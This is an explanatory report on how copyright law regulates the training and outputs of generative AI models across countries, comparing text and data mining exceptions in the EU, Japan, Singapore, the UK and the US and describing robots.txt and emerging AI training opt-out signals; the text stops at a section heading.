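# Regulating what AI models are trained on versus what they produce, and how each rule fares across borders

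## How rules on training and rules on outputs reach an AI developer

A generative AI model produces text, images, music or code on request. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing material, much of which is under copyright because copyright arises automatically for most of what people write, draw or record. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a committee of the British House of Lords in 2023 that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted works. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024), a study of where developers can lawfully train, quotes this submission at the start.

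Governments can regulate AI models through input-side rules, which cover what goes into making a model, such as data or computing power, or output-side rules, which cover what the finished model produces or does. They have tried both in copyright law. Copyright law also differs between countries, and a finished model crosses borders as easily as any other file, so copyright is a good area for studying whether developers choose a country for its rules.

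### From collection to answer

Developers begin work on a model by collecting data. They run crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies, or download archives that others have crawled. For its 2020 language model GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, web pages it had scraped itself and Common Crawl, an open archive of nearly a trillion words. Engineers then filter out junk and abusive text, convert the rest to a single format and store it, making more copies as they go. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to make copies of it (the reproduction right). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), assembling a dataset clearly involves that right, even if the developer deletes the files afterwards.

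To train a model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training software feeds in a passage, computes the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually follows becomes a little more likely. In the Copyright Office's example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". OpenAI used more than 300 billion tokens to train GPT-3.

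The developer makes more copies at this stage, moving the dataset to fast storage and holding each batch of text in memory for a moment. Under American law, whether a momentary copy counts can depend on how long it lasts. One appeals court held that software in a computer's memory counted, because it stayed there long enough for a technician to consult it. Another held that a buffer did not count when it kept each piece of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds. The question matters little for AI, because the developer already has longer-lived copies of the same works on disk.

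Training produces a file of weights far smaller than the training data. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training collection contains some 80,000 gigabytes of pictures. The file cannot hold all of those pictures, but it can hold a few. Given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", an image model returned a portrait almost identical to one in its training data. This is called memorisation, the storing of training material in a model so that a user can get it back almost exactly. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copying a set of weights infringes only where the weights have retained a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. Where they have, anyone who copies the file may infringe, including a company that had no part in the training.

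A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done. A customer of a hosted model receives only its outputs, while downloading a published model puts a complete copy of the weights, including any memorised works, in the customer's country.

In the last stage, the model generates an answer by repeatedly computing a probable next token and adding it to the text. Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up information and copies web pages when a user makes a request, long after training has ended. The Copyright Office considers an answer that closely replicates a film still or a news story likely to infringe the reproduction right.

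European lawyers divide the process in much the same way. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian operator of news portals sued over answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), independent advice given to the court on 3 November 2026, separately considers the steps before and during training, the trained model, the retrieval of articles and the final answer. The court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), summarises his view that EU law generally allows the use of protected works for training, but that a chatbot's answer can infringe a publisher's rights. An answer's legality depends largely on whether it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer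 needs the original, and on whether the chatbot bypassed a barrier such as a paywall. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Copyright lawyers call this division the input-output dichotomy, and not everyone expected it to survive the case. In March, Guadamuz (2026) objected to a line of questions Szpunar had asked at the hearing, in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Szpunar kept training and outputs separate in his November opinion.

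### How a country's law finds its way to a developer

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data to find patterns. The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines it as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. Several countries' copyright laws permit the copying that mining needs. The permission often carries a condition of lawful access, meaning that the miner was entitled to read the material in the first place. In the EU, commercial miners also face the opt-out: a copyright owner can state that nobody may mine a work, and the permission then lapses for that work. Scholars dispute whether training a generative model counts as mining at all, as Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, reports. (He wrote the brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank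 that received money for the project from Meta and Google.)

These rules apply within one country at a time, or within the EU. Under the principle of territoriality, a country's copyright law covers only acts done in that country, so a court must first settle where the copying happened. This is usually easy because, as Rättzén puts it, a download on to a server in country A is an act in country A.

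Cases are harder when an engineer in country B orders copying in country A. In *Subafilms* (1994) an American appeals court held that a company did not infringe American copyright merely by authorising, from within the United States, the distribution of copies abroad. Another had held in *Update Art* (1988) that American law may reach copying abroad if an infringing act in the United States made it possible. According to Rättzén, the prevailing approach is to judge whoever gives the order by the law that governs the copying itself, so the engineer in B is not liable if the copying was lawful in A.

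Online trade needs a different test, because people can open a website from anywhere. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a trader targeted customers in the country concerned, and it is not enough that they could open the page. To decide this, national courts look at such things as language, advertising and delivery arrangements.

Legislators can also attach a rule to the supply of a model in their market. The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when, in the course of business, it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU, even for free. A rule that applies on this basis is a market-access rule, and it can cover what a model is trained on as well as what it produces.

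Lawmakers use market-access rules partly because they fear jurisdictional arbitrage, in which a company locates an activity in the country with the most lenient rule while serving customers elsewhere.

### Two questions and four kinds of rule

Rules on AI developers differ in whether they regulate a model's inputs or its outputs, and in whether they apply because of where the developer acts or where the product is sold. Debates about AI regulation often treat these two distinctions as one, because the best-known rules on training are copyright rules, which apply where the copying takes place, and the best-known rules on outputs apply to products on sale. But a rule on training could depend on the place of sale, and a rule on outputs could depend on where the developer acts. Szpunar kept the two distinctions apart by considering whether EU law can protect against training outside the Union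 at all, and separately whether the text and data mining exception covers the copies that training requires.

| | Applies where the act happens | Applies where the product is sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Input-side rule** | EU copyright directive, Article 4: anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the owner has opted out | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(c): the provider of a general-purpose AI model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs |
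| **Output-side rule** | US Copyright Act, reproduction right: an answer that copies a protected work can infringe | EU AI Act, Article 50(2): providers must label synthetic content |

(A general-purpose AI model, in the Act's vocabulary, is one able to do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model.)

Patent law has for decades had a rule like the one in the top right cell, which looks the oddest because it makes a sale in one country depend on conduct in another. Where a country protects the products of a patented manufacturing process, the patent owner can act against imports made by that process abroad, even if anyone was free to use the process in the country of manufacture. The Paris Convention, an international treaty, expressly provides for this. Rättzén points out that no copyright treaty has a matching provision, and he proposes that states negotiate one.

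The place where a model is trained and the place where it is sold can be in different countries. With answers, the place of the act and the place of sale tend to be the same, because the user who prompts the model is also the customer. Rättzén locates an infringing answer at least where that user is. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), a dispute over sports data sent from a foreign web server, the EU's Court of Justice refused to locate the act solely at the server, because a company could then escape the law of the country it was serving by moving its machines. That reasoning could also answer the objection that an AI answer, like a training copy, should be located at the server, which may be in another country.

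### Copying in country A, selling in country B

Suppose a developer copies a large library of books on servers in country A, where the law allows copying for training. It trains a chatbot there and sells subscriptions in country B, where the same copying would be unlawful. Country B has a rule of each of the four kinds.

B's rule on copying does not apply, because nobody copied the books in B. Quintais discusses a version of this case from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, in which A is Japan and B is the EU. It is uncertain whether a European court could hear the owner's claim. If it did, it would judge the training by Japanese law, and the developer would probably win.

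The input-side rule triggered by sale applies from the day the developer offers the model in B, but it may not help the owners of the books much. In the EU's version, the developer must have a policy. On Quintais's reading, a breach of that duty leads to a fine from the regulator but gives the owners no copyright claim.

B's reproduction right applies only to chatbot answers that copy recognisable parts of a book. Such answers are rare. In one test cited by Rättzén, an early version of Stable Diffusion was given 100,000 randomly chosen captions, and about 1.2 per cent of them produced pictures that might be close enough to a training image to count as duplicates. The rate may be different for books and for later models. The labelling rule applies to everything the chatbot writes, but it doesn't help the authors, because readers learn from the label only that a machine produced the text.

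If an author in B objects to the copying itself, therefore, only the rule on training directly addresses that objection, and the developer avoids that rule by training in A. Rättzén calls this the "transnational data loophole" but doubts that it deserves all the attention it gets. One book among a billion works contributes very little to the model's value, and the threat to an author's income comes from competition from the model's output, most of which infringes no copyright.

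Small changes to the facts alter the result. If the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller, specialised collection) on a server in B, B's copying rule applies to that collection. If the developer publishes the weights and a customer in B downloads them, the download also copies any memorised passages into B, at least if B's courts agree with the US Copyright Office's analysis. If the developer withdraws from B altogether, B's rules tied to sale no longer apply to it.

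### The claim about moving abroad

The example suggests that, in general, rules on training push developers to train abroad, while rules on outputs apply wherever the customers are. Companies have warned for years that training would move. OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints". The chipmaker Qualcomm told the Copyright Office that a strict or even uncertain American law would encourage companies to develop AI tools elsewhere. Both companies would gain from a lenient law, so their warnings are weak evidence of what they would do under a strict one. Rättzén thinks relocation is easy and perhaps only a matter of time, but he wrote in 2024 that he had seen no case of it.

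The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), on the Like Company case, raises a different worry, that a rash decision would leave Europe buying AI as a service from multinationals based elsewhere. This could happen without any company leaving, because European developers could fail to start or grow, and a search for companies that left would miss it.

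The first half of the claim depends on several conditions. The laws of A and B must differ, which can be checked in their statutes. Copying in A must put the developer beyond B's reach, which courts decide, and B must not have restored its reach through a rule tied to sale. B's rule must also affect developers in practice. If crawlers ignore opt-outs and nobody enforces them, a developer has little reason to avoid B. Measurements of crawling can show how often crawlers ignore opt-outs.

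It is hard to tell whether the saving justifies the move. Cross-country statistics can test whether places with lenient text and data mining laws have more AI activity, although such places may also be richer or have more engineers. Economic forecasts estimate the cost of strict rules, but a forecast that assumes developers will leave is not evidence that they do. The most direct evidence is the record of where companies have trained their models. However, developers also need electricity, chips and staff, and any of these could explain why a company put a data centre in a country with a lenient copyright law.

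The second half of the claim is limited because an output-side rule reaches a developer through its customers, and the developer can give those customers up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's coming AI rules and would stop operating there if it could not. Rättzén expects some developers to abandon stricter markets or build separate models for them if more countries extend their copyright law to training done abroad. Market-access rules on inputs carry the same risk. The relevant evidence here is which models companies have withheld from which countries, and what they changed in order to stay.

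## What national laws say about copying works for AI training

A developer can gain from moving abroad only if copyright law differs between countries, and international treaties limit how far it can differ. Under the three-step test, which appears in several of these treaties, a country may create exceptions to copyright only for certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the quite different positions that countries have taken on AI training within those limits.

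A hypothetical case helps show how the laws differ. A newspaper puts its articles online for free. It forbids text and data mining in its terms of use and lists AI companies' crawlers in its robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. A university and an AI company each want to copy the whole archive to train a model.

### The EU's two permissions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains one permission for researchers (Article 3) and another for everyone (Article 4). Member states must write both into national law.

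Article 3 covers universities, other research organisations, libraries, museums and archives. They may copy works to which they have lawful access to mine them for scientific research, and they may keep the copies, stored securely, to verify their results. Owners cannot opt out. Under Article 7, a contract term that conflicts with this permission is unenforceable.

Lawful access includes material that is free to read online, so the university may copy the newspaper's archive despite the terms of use. The newspaper may still protect its servers, for example against a flood of downloads, but only as far as their security requires.

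The AI company cannot get the same treatment by setting up its own research institute, because an institute does not qualify as a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Universities may still form genuine partnerships with companies and use their partners' mining tools.

The company therefore has to rely on Article 4, which covers commercial mining but does not apply where the owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable, and the directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Under that wording, the newspaper's terms probably bar the AI company from mining until it buys a licence, though lawyers still dispute which signals qualify. A contract can also override the permission, because Article 7 does not mention Article 4. For example, a company whose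 database subscription forbids mining cannot rely on Article 4 to mine the database.

The legislators explained the difference in the preamble. They expected an exception limited to research to do owners minimal harm, so they told member states not to provide compensation. Outside research, they wanted owners to still be able to sell licences for mining.

Article 3 provides no exception to the separate EU right that protects computer programs against copying, but Article 4 does. A university that wants to train a coding model on published source code must therefore rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs like any company.

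Both articles cover only copying and the extraction of data. Neither permits a miner to publish the collected works as a dataset.

### Japan's enjoyment test

Japan enacted the world's first data-mining exception in 2009 and widened it in 2018 into Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, which gives copyright owners no opt-out. Anyone may use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is not to enjoy, or let someone else enjoy, "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". The article gives data analysis as an example of such a purpose. The idea is that people pay for a novel to read it, and a program that calculates statistics about its words does not replace a reader. During the 2018 reform, officials classed such uses as not normally harming the copyright owner.

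Ueno (2024), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, considers Japan's exception stronger than those of other countries. It does not restrict who mines or why, and the miner needs neither lawful access nor a lawful copy. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners, also notes that the exception covers commercial use and does not require lawful access. Because it permits use "in any way", it also covers transferring works to others, so a Japanese company may be able to give a training collection to another developer. Article 4 of the EU directive does not permit this.

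Generative AI made the enjoyment test harder to apply, because people read, watch and listen to what the models produce. A legal subcommittee of the Cultural Council at the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, debated the matter from July 2023. The subcommittee received 24,938 public comments and published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* in March 2024. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, was a member.

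The subcommittee concluded that Article 30-4 does not apply if a purpose of enjoyment exists alongside the purpose of analysis. Its main example is a developer who trains an existing model further on certain works, intending it to output all or part of their original expression. The mere fact that a model reproduces some of its training material does not ordinarily prove this intention, but reproduction that occurs "remarkably frequently" may count as one factor. The subcommittee added "remarkably" to its draft after Ueno objected that, without it, companies would feel obliged to install safeguards against frequent reproduction to keep the exception.

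Some Japanese scholars reject the whole approach. They argue that mining always counts as use without enjoyment because the article names data analysis as an example. Ueno finds the subcommittee's position understandable because another provision, Article 47-5, already deals with services that show small parts of works alongside the results of a search or analysis, such as plagiarism checkers that display matching passages. Chatbots that look up web pages to answer a question may also fall under Article 47-5 if what they show is minor and incidental.

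Article 30-4 also does not permit a use that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", a limit that closely resembles the last part of the three-step test. The subcommittee argued at length over what this covers. Suppose a developer trains a model only on one studio's films, and the model then produces thousands of pictures in the studio's style. Under the conventional view, which the subcommittee adopted, the studio's loss of business does not count unless the pictures share its original expression, because copyright does not protect style. Several members disagreed, and the published text records both views.

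Members did agree that the limit applies to databases sold for mining. The newspaper's position depends on the scope of that agreement. According to the *General Understanding*, a company may lose the permission if it scrapes free articles to avoid paying for a data feed the publisher sells for analysis. It may also lose the permission if it bypasses a technical block when that block and the publisher's past business suggest the publisher plans to sell such a database.

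The UK government and Ueno read this guidance differently. The UK government says Article 30-4 does not cover material that its owner has restricted by technical means such as robots.txt, which would give Japan something close to an opt-out. Ueno says robots.txt achieves little by itself. The newspaper can complain only if it sells a database organised for analysis, or there is evidence that it plans to, and the company's copies reproduce what is original in the selection or arrangement of that database. Even then, it can complain only about the database, and copying the individual articles remains lawful.

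Ueno knows the drafting history well because he pressed for the final wording that confines the point to the database. He is also an advocate who has promoted Japan as a "Paradise for Machine learning" for years. The Agency seems less strict than he is. In a July 2024 checklist, it told owners they could lawfully prevent unauthorised training by selling a collection that includes their works as an AI training dataset. Ueno thinks this advice may mislead them. The *General Understanding* is guidance on how to interpret the Act, so the disagreement will last until a court rules on it.

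The newspaper's terms of use may not help it either, because Japanese lawyers debate whether a contract can forbid what copyright law permits. Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* discusses this as the "override problem".

### Singapore's void contract terms

Section 187 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 voids any contract term to the extent that it directly or indirectly excludes or restricts "computational data analysis" (LawPlayer, *Copyright Act 2021 s 187*, 2021). This is Singapore's term for data mining, and it expressly includes machine learning.

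Section 244, which LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* gives in full, lets anyone copy a work for computational data analysis or to prepare it for analysis. They may not use the copy for anything else, and may supply it to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research. They must also have lawful access. The section's two examples of failing this condition are getting round a paywall and breaching a database's terms of use, except terms that section 187 makes void.

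The section also lets a miner work from an infringing copy if the miner does not know that it infringes. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the miner must also have had no reasonable way of knowing that the site was one. A developer that knowingly downloads books from a pirate library therefore loses the permission, unless it needs infringing copies for a purpose the government has prescribed.

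A 2021 law in Singapore allows copying works for analysis, and the Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026) says this exception covers generative AI models. Some people had doubted this, arguing that developers copy works partly so that the model can generate output, and so not only for analysis. The ministry replies that the limit on purpose concerns the training phase, when works serve as data to improve a program. The exception also covers commercial training, since nothing in the section confines it to non-commercial use. It does not cover an infringing answer from the finished model.

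According to the consultation paper, complying with robots.txt is voluntary, and the file is not one of the access controls that the Act forbids people to circumvent.

The AI company may copy the newspaper's archive in Singapore because the articles are free to read, the ban on mining is void and the robots.txt file has no legal force. To keep the company out, the newspaper would have to put its archive behind a paywall. The ministry presents this as the owner's main safeguard, since the owner can charge for access at a price that reflects use in training. But once the company has paid, the newspaper cannot use a contract term to stop it from mining the archive.

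Other contract terms are harder to classify. A daily limit on how many pages a subscriber may download from a database might be an ordinary condition of access, which makes further downloading unlawful, or an indirect restriction on analysis, which is void. Some of those Singapore's Ministry of Law consulted want the Act to provide that access in breach of contract is never lawful access. The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a body that serves the legal profession, published a report in January on reforming the exception. It covers breach of contract, machine-readable instructions on websites, outsourced analysis and how the exception applies across borders. The ministry's consultation closed on 5 November, so the rules on access may still change.

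### The UK's narrow exception and the plan it dropped

Since 2014, section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* has allowed a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practical, and may not give the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's authorisation. A contract cannot override the exception. The UK Intellectual Property Office's guide *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) adds that researchers still have to buy subscriptions to the material they want to mine.

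The university may therefore copy the newspaper's archive for non-commercial research, but the AI company would need a licence even if the newspaper had no robots.txt file or terms of use.

Some developers have pointed to another British exception, which covers temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no economic significance of their own. Web browsers depend on it when they store a page for display. A training collection that a developer keeps on disk for months does not fit that description well.

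In December 2024 the UK government consulted on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence for all AI training, creating a broad data mining exception, or creating a broad exception with an opt-out and transparency duties. It preferred the last, which would widen the existing exception and resembled Article 4 of the EU directive. Of the 11,520 responses, 81 per cent favoured compulsory licensing, 10 per cent favoured no change and 3 per cent favoured the government's plan. Most responses reflected the views of copyright owners, and many repeated template letters, so the figures are a better guide to which groups mobilised than to public opinion.

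The plan also had little support among the companies it was meant to attract. Creators and developers both objected to the opt-out. Creators expected it to protect few works. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for writers, illustrators and other creators, said that individuals could not opt out large volumes of work, which would leave a large part of British culture free for training by default. Several developers expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be useless. OpenAI also worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs before each training run, remove the works concerned and retrain.

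The government could not establish which side was right, and it said it could not reliably forecast how many works would remain available under an opt-out. In its March 2026 report it announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It also cited gaps in the economic evidence and noted that courts were still interpreting the EU's version. It has not chosen a replacement, so section 29A remains the limit of what British text and data miners may do without a licence.

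Strict rules of this kind affect large and small AI firms differently. Large firms told the consultation that they train their general-purpose models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Smaller British firms more often fine-tune an existing model on specialised data, and the government thinks they are less able to do that work abroad. They also have less money for legal advice on foreign law.

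### Fair use, and countries still deciding

The United States has no statute on text and data mining, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. Courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the work's market. Lawful access, opt-outs and contracts are not among these factors. Owners have reportedly brought more than 70 AI copyright cases in American courts, most of them involving fair use, and the main questions remain unsettled.

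Fair use could prove as generous to developers as Japan's exception. But while a company in Singapore can check its plans against the conditions in section 244 before it copies anything, a company in the United States may not find out whether its copying was fair until years later. The UK government therefore describes training as lawful, "or argued to be lawful", in the countries that developers prefer.

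South Korea and Israel also have fair-use defences, though the UK government counts South Korea among the countries still developing a position on AI. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception. Canada consulted on the matter in 2023 and 2024 and is still considering its options.

India is considering a scheme unlike any of these. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a mandatory blanket licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyright content they had lawful access to without negotiating with the owners, but they would have to pay. A government agency would collect the money and pass it to collective rights organisations, which would pay the owners. The newspaper could not refuse the AI company but would receive a share of the payments. A consultation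 on the paper closed in February 2026.

### The regimes side by side

The table lists the main permissions. The last column applies each one to the AI company that wants to copy the newspaper's free archive.

| Law | Who may mine, and for what | Lawful access needed? | Can owners opt out? | Can a contract forbid it? | Other limits | May the AI company copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 3** | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives, for scientific research | Yes | No | No | Secure storage of copies | No, it does not qualify |
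| **EU, Article 4** | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copies kept only as long as mining requires | Probably not without a licence |
| **Japan, Article 30-4** | Anyone, if the purpose is not enjoyment | No | No | Debated | No unreasonable prejudice to the owner | Yes on Ueno's reading, no on the UK government's |
| **Singapore, section 244** | Anyone, for computational data analysis | Yes | No | No | Limits on sharing copies and on using pirated ones | Yes |
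| **UK, section 29A** | Anyone, for non-commercial research | Yes | No | No | Acknowledgement; no passing on of copies | No |
| **US, fair use** | Anyone, if a court finds the use fair | Not a listed factor | Not a listed factor | Not a listed factor | Four factors, weighed case by case | Unsettled |

In both the EU and Singapore, an article that is free to read online satisfies the condition of lawful access, so the condition matters mostly for material behind a paywall. The EU also lets publishers opt out, so a publisher there can offer its articles free to readers and withhold them from commercial miners. Singapore has no opt-out, so a publisher there has to charge for access or let miners in along with everyone else.

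Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, compared copyright law in 14 jurisdictions and counted only four that explicitly permit AI training: the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Statutes in Japan and Singapore do explicitly permit it, as does EU law unless rightsholders opt out. "Explicitly" is too strong for the United States, where permission depends on a general defence and courts are still deciding how it applies to AI.

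According to Cullen International, most of the other ten jurisdictions, including Brazil and China, prohibit such use, are still debating it or have not addressed it in law. China has issued guidelines for its courts on AI and copyright, but those Cullen International describes concern whether AI output can have copyright and do not settle whether developers may copy works for training.

The firm found no jurisdiction with a fully working mandatory opt-out. The EU has the most developed framework, but there is no agreed technical standard for signalling an opt-out. No jurisdiction in the comparison runs a scheme to compensate owners for unauthorised training.

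A developer deterred by British law could find a more permissive one elsewhere, but comparing the laws doesn't show whether any developer has done so, or whether developers obey the conditions in the countries where they already work. An opt-out under Article 4 has the same legal effect whether crawlers respect it or ignore it. Many British copyright owners opposed the government's plan partly because they expected developers to ignore opt-outs.

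The UK government expects permissive copyright law to attract AI training, but it also expects computing resources, energy costs and support for startups to affect where developers train. It gives the United States and China as examples of places where developers train many of the largest models. US law leaves the legality of training to the courts, and Cullen International does not list China among the jurisdictions that explicitly allow it. The government's examples do not include Japan or Singapore, which have the broadest written permissions.

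## How owners opt out, and whether crawlers comply

An opt-out changes a training set only if the people who assemble the data see it and act on it. In *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, which describes a workshop of internet engineers, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) separate declarations, such as terms of service, metadata and robots.txt, from active measures, such as paywalls and blocking a crawler's internet address. Unlike a paywall, a declaration works only if the crawler's operator reads it and obeys, so it matters that Article 4 of the EU directive gives some declarations legal force.

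### The route from a website to a training set

The newspaper from the previous section, which wants readers and search engines but no AI training, might put this file at the top level of its website under the name robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler and CCBot is Common Crawl's. A compliant crawler downloads this robots.txt file before it fetches any page, finds the group of lines under its name, and skips the paths listed after "Disallow". A single slash means the whole site. The group marked with an asterisk applies to every crawler the file does not name, and here it allows search engines to crawl the site. It also allows any new AI crawler the file does not name, until the newspaper learns of it and adds two lines to block it.

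Companies also run several crawlers each. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot collects pages for search results in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user asks for it. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for site owners, warns that blocking GPTBot does not block the other two. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that OpenAI has removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, so the file may not stop that fetcher.

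Google, by contrast, fetches the page with its ordinary search crawler, then checks whether the site has disallowed "Google-Extended", a name that belongs to no crawler. If so, Google keeps the page out of Gemini's training but not out of search. This is the company's own convention. The robots.txt standard covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards, as Google explained in a video in October (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*).

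The newspaper can also opt out page by page. A server sends each page or picture with headers, which are lines of information the reader never sees, and one of them can include the label "noai". The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the label in 2022, and no standards body has adopted it. A crawler sees the header only after requesting the file, and a picture saved without its headers no longer carries the opt-out.

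Opt-outs stored in a file's metadata last longer. In 2023 the IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, and the PLUS Coalition, a picture-licensing group, defined a vocabulary for data-mining permissions (IPTC, 2025). A photographer can use it to write a refusal into the image itself. The refusal stays with each copy until a program strips it out, as websites often do when they resize pictures.

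Owners can state a refusal in their terms of service, in ordinary sentences that a person can read easily but a simple crawler cannot. They can also list their works in a registry, a central database separate from the website, which developers check their collections against. Spawning, an artist-founded company, runs one for images called "Do Not Train". A registry can cover copies that the owner does not control, but the developer has to recognise that an image in its collection is the same as one on the list.

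European publishers can also use signals designed for Article 4, including the TDMRep protocol for reserving mining rights and a Czech industry standard that PPC Land (2026) reported in March. Sites that use one kind of signal often omit the others. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which tracks the signals on news sites, attributes this patchy overlap partly to their different audiences.

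Even when a crawler's operator respects every opt-out it finds, the pages it collects go into an archive that other developers often use. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but forgets to block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, will still appear in Common Crawl's archive, which any developer may download. The developer's own crawler never visits the newspaper or reads its robots.txt, so to honour the refusal the developer would have to look up the rules of every site in the archive and delete the pages concerned. Anthropic, for example, states in its notice on training data that its crawler respects robots.txt, and that it also uses datasets that third parties have gathered and made openly available.

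### The attempt to agree on one signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences to replace the lists of crawler names with a few common terms. The group has two main drafts. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define the terms, and Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, define where to put them. A site could send the refusal as a page header or add one line to its robots.txt:

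```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The file lets every crawler fetch everything but asks them not to train on it. The value "y" would mean that training is welcome, and a site that gives neither value leaves its preference unknown. Keller and Thomson define training as any use of a file to "modify the learned parameters of an AI model" that generates content. This includes fine-tuning as well as the first training run, but not a chatbot looking up the article to answer a question. A second term, "search", covers services that direct people to the original page. A site that allows search also allows the search engine to train its own models on the page, if it uses them only for search.

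When an owner's signals conflict, such as a header that allows training and a robots.txt file that forbids it, the stricter one applies, though a licence between the owner and the developer would normally override both. The format is case-sensitive, so a site owner who tries to refuse by typing "Train-AI=n" has expressed no preference.

The drafts do not force anyone to comply. Keller and Thomson write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. The group's charter also excludes enforcement, registries and the auditing of AI training, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. The group was due to submit both drafts to the IETF's steering body in August 2026. By 5 October neither had reached that stage, and only the drafts' own developers had tried them out, according to *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a tracker run by the software company Lumar. The August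 version of the vocabulary opens with a notice that the group has not agreed on its contents.

On 30 October Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would not wait. They will honour a signal from a separate draft that Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted to the IETF the same day. In the draft's own example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, a site refuses training on everything but its press kit:

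```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The entry looks like a rule for a crawler, but no crawler has that name. Kelley used the existing format because crawlers can already read it, whereas Google's robots.txt software discards lines it does not recognise, such as "Content-Usage". In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) argues that the main benefit for owners is not having to keep up with a growing list of crawler names. She also points out that the draft has no formal standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 each year, and the working group has not yet considered Kelley's. She thinks this may not matter if site owners adopt the signal, since the largest AI companies have committed to supporting it by 2027.

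None of the companies had begun to honour the opt-out when they made their announcements. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google intends to in early 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to do so "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Sasson (2026) wrote in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Anthropic had announced nothing, while Rijo quoted Kelley's message to the working group that Anthropic had started building support. Both can be true, because Kelley gave no date and wrote to a mailing list.

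The signal will also mean different things at different companies. Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that name. Google-Extended also controls grounding, Google's word for looking up pages while the model answers, so a newspaper that refuses training disappears from some of Gemini's answers. Microsoft gives sites a separate preference for grounding. OpenAI has not explained which rule it will follow if a site's new entry conflicts with its old GPTBot entry.

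No existing robots.txt file expresses a preference under this scheme, even if it blocks all crawlers with an asterisk, because the asterisk does not match the new name. Switching to new signals can also cancel an owner's earlier opt-outs. Some sites now use the tags NoArchive and NoCache to keep pages out of Microsoft's AI. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects either of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's pages, including those the owner has not yet converted.

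### What "machine-readable" means in law

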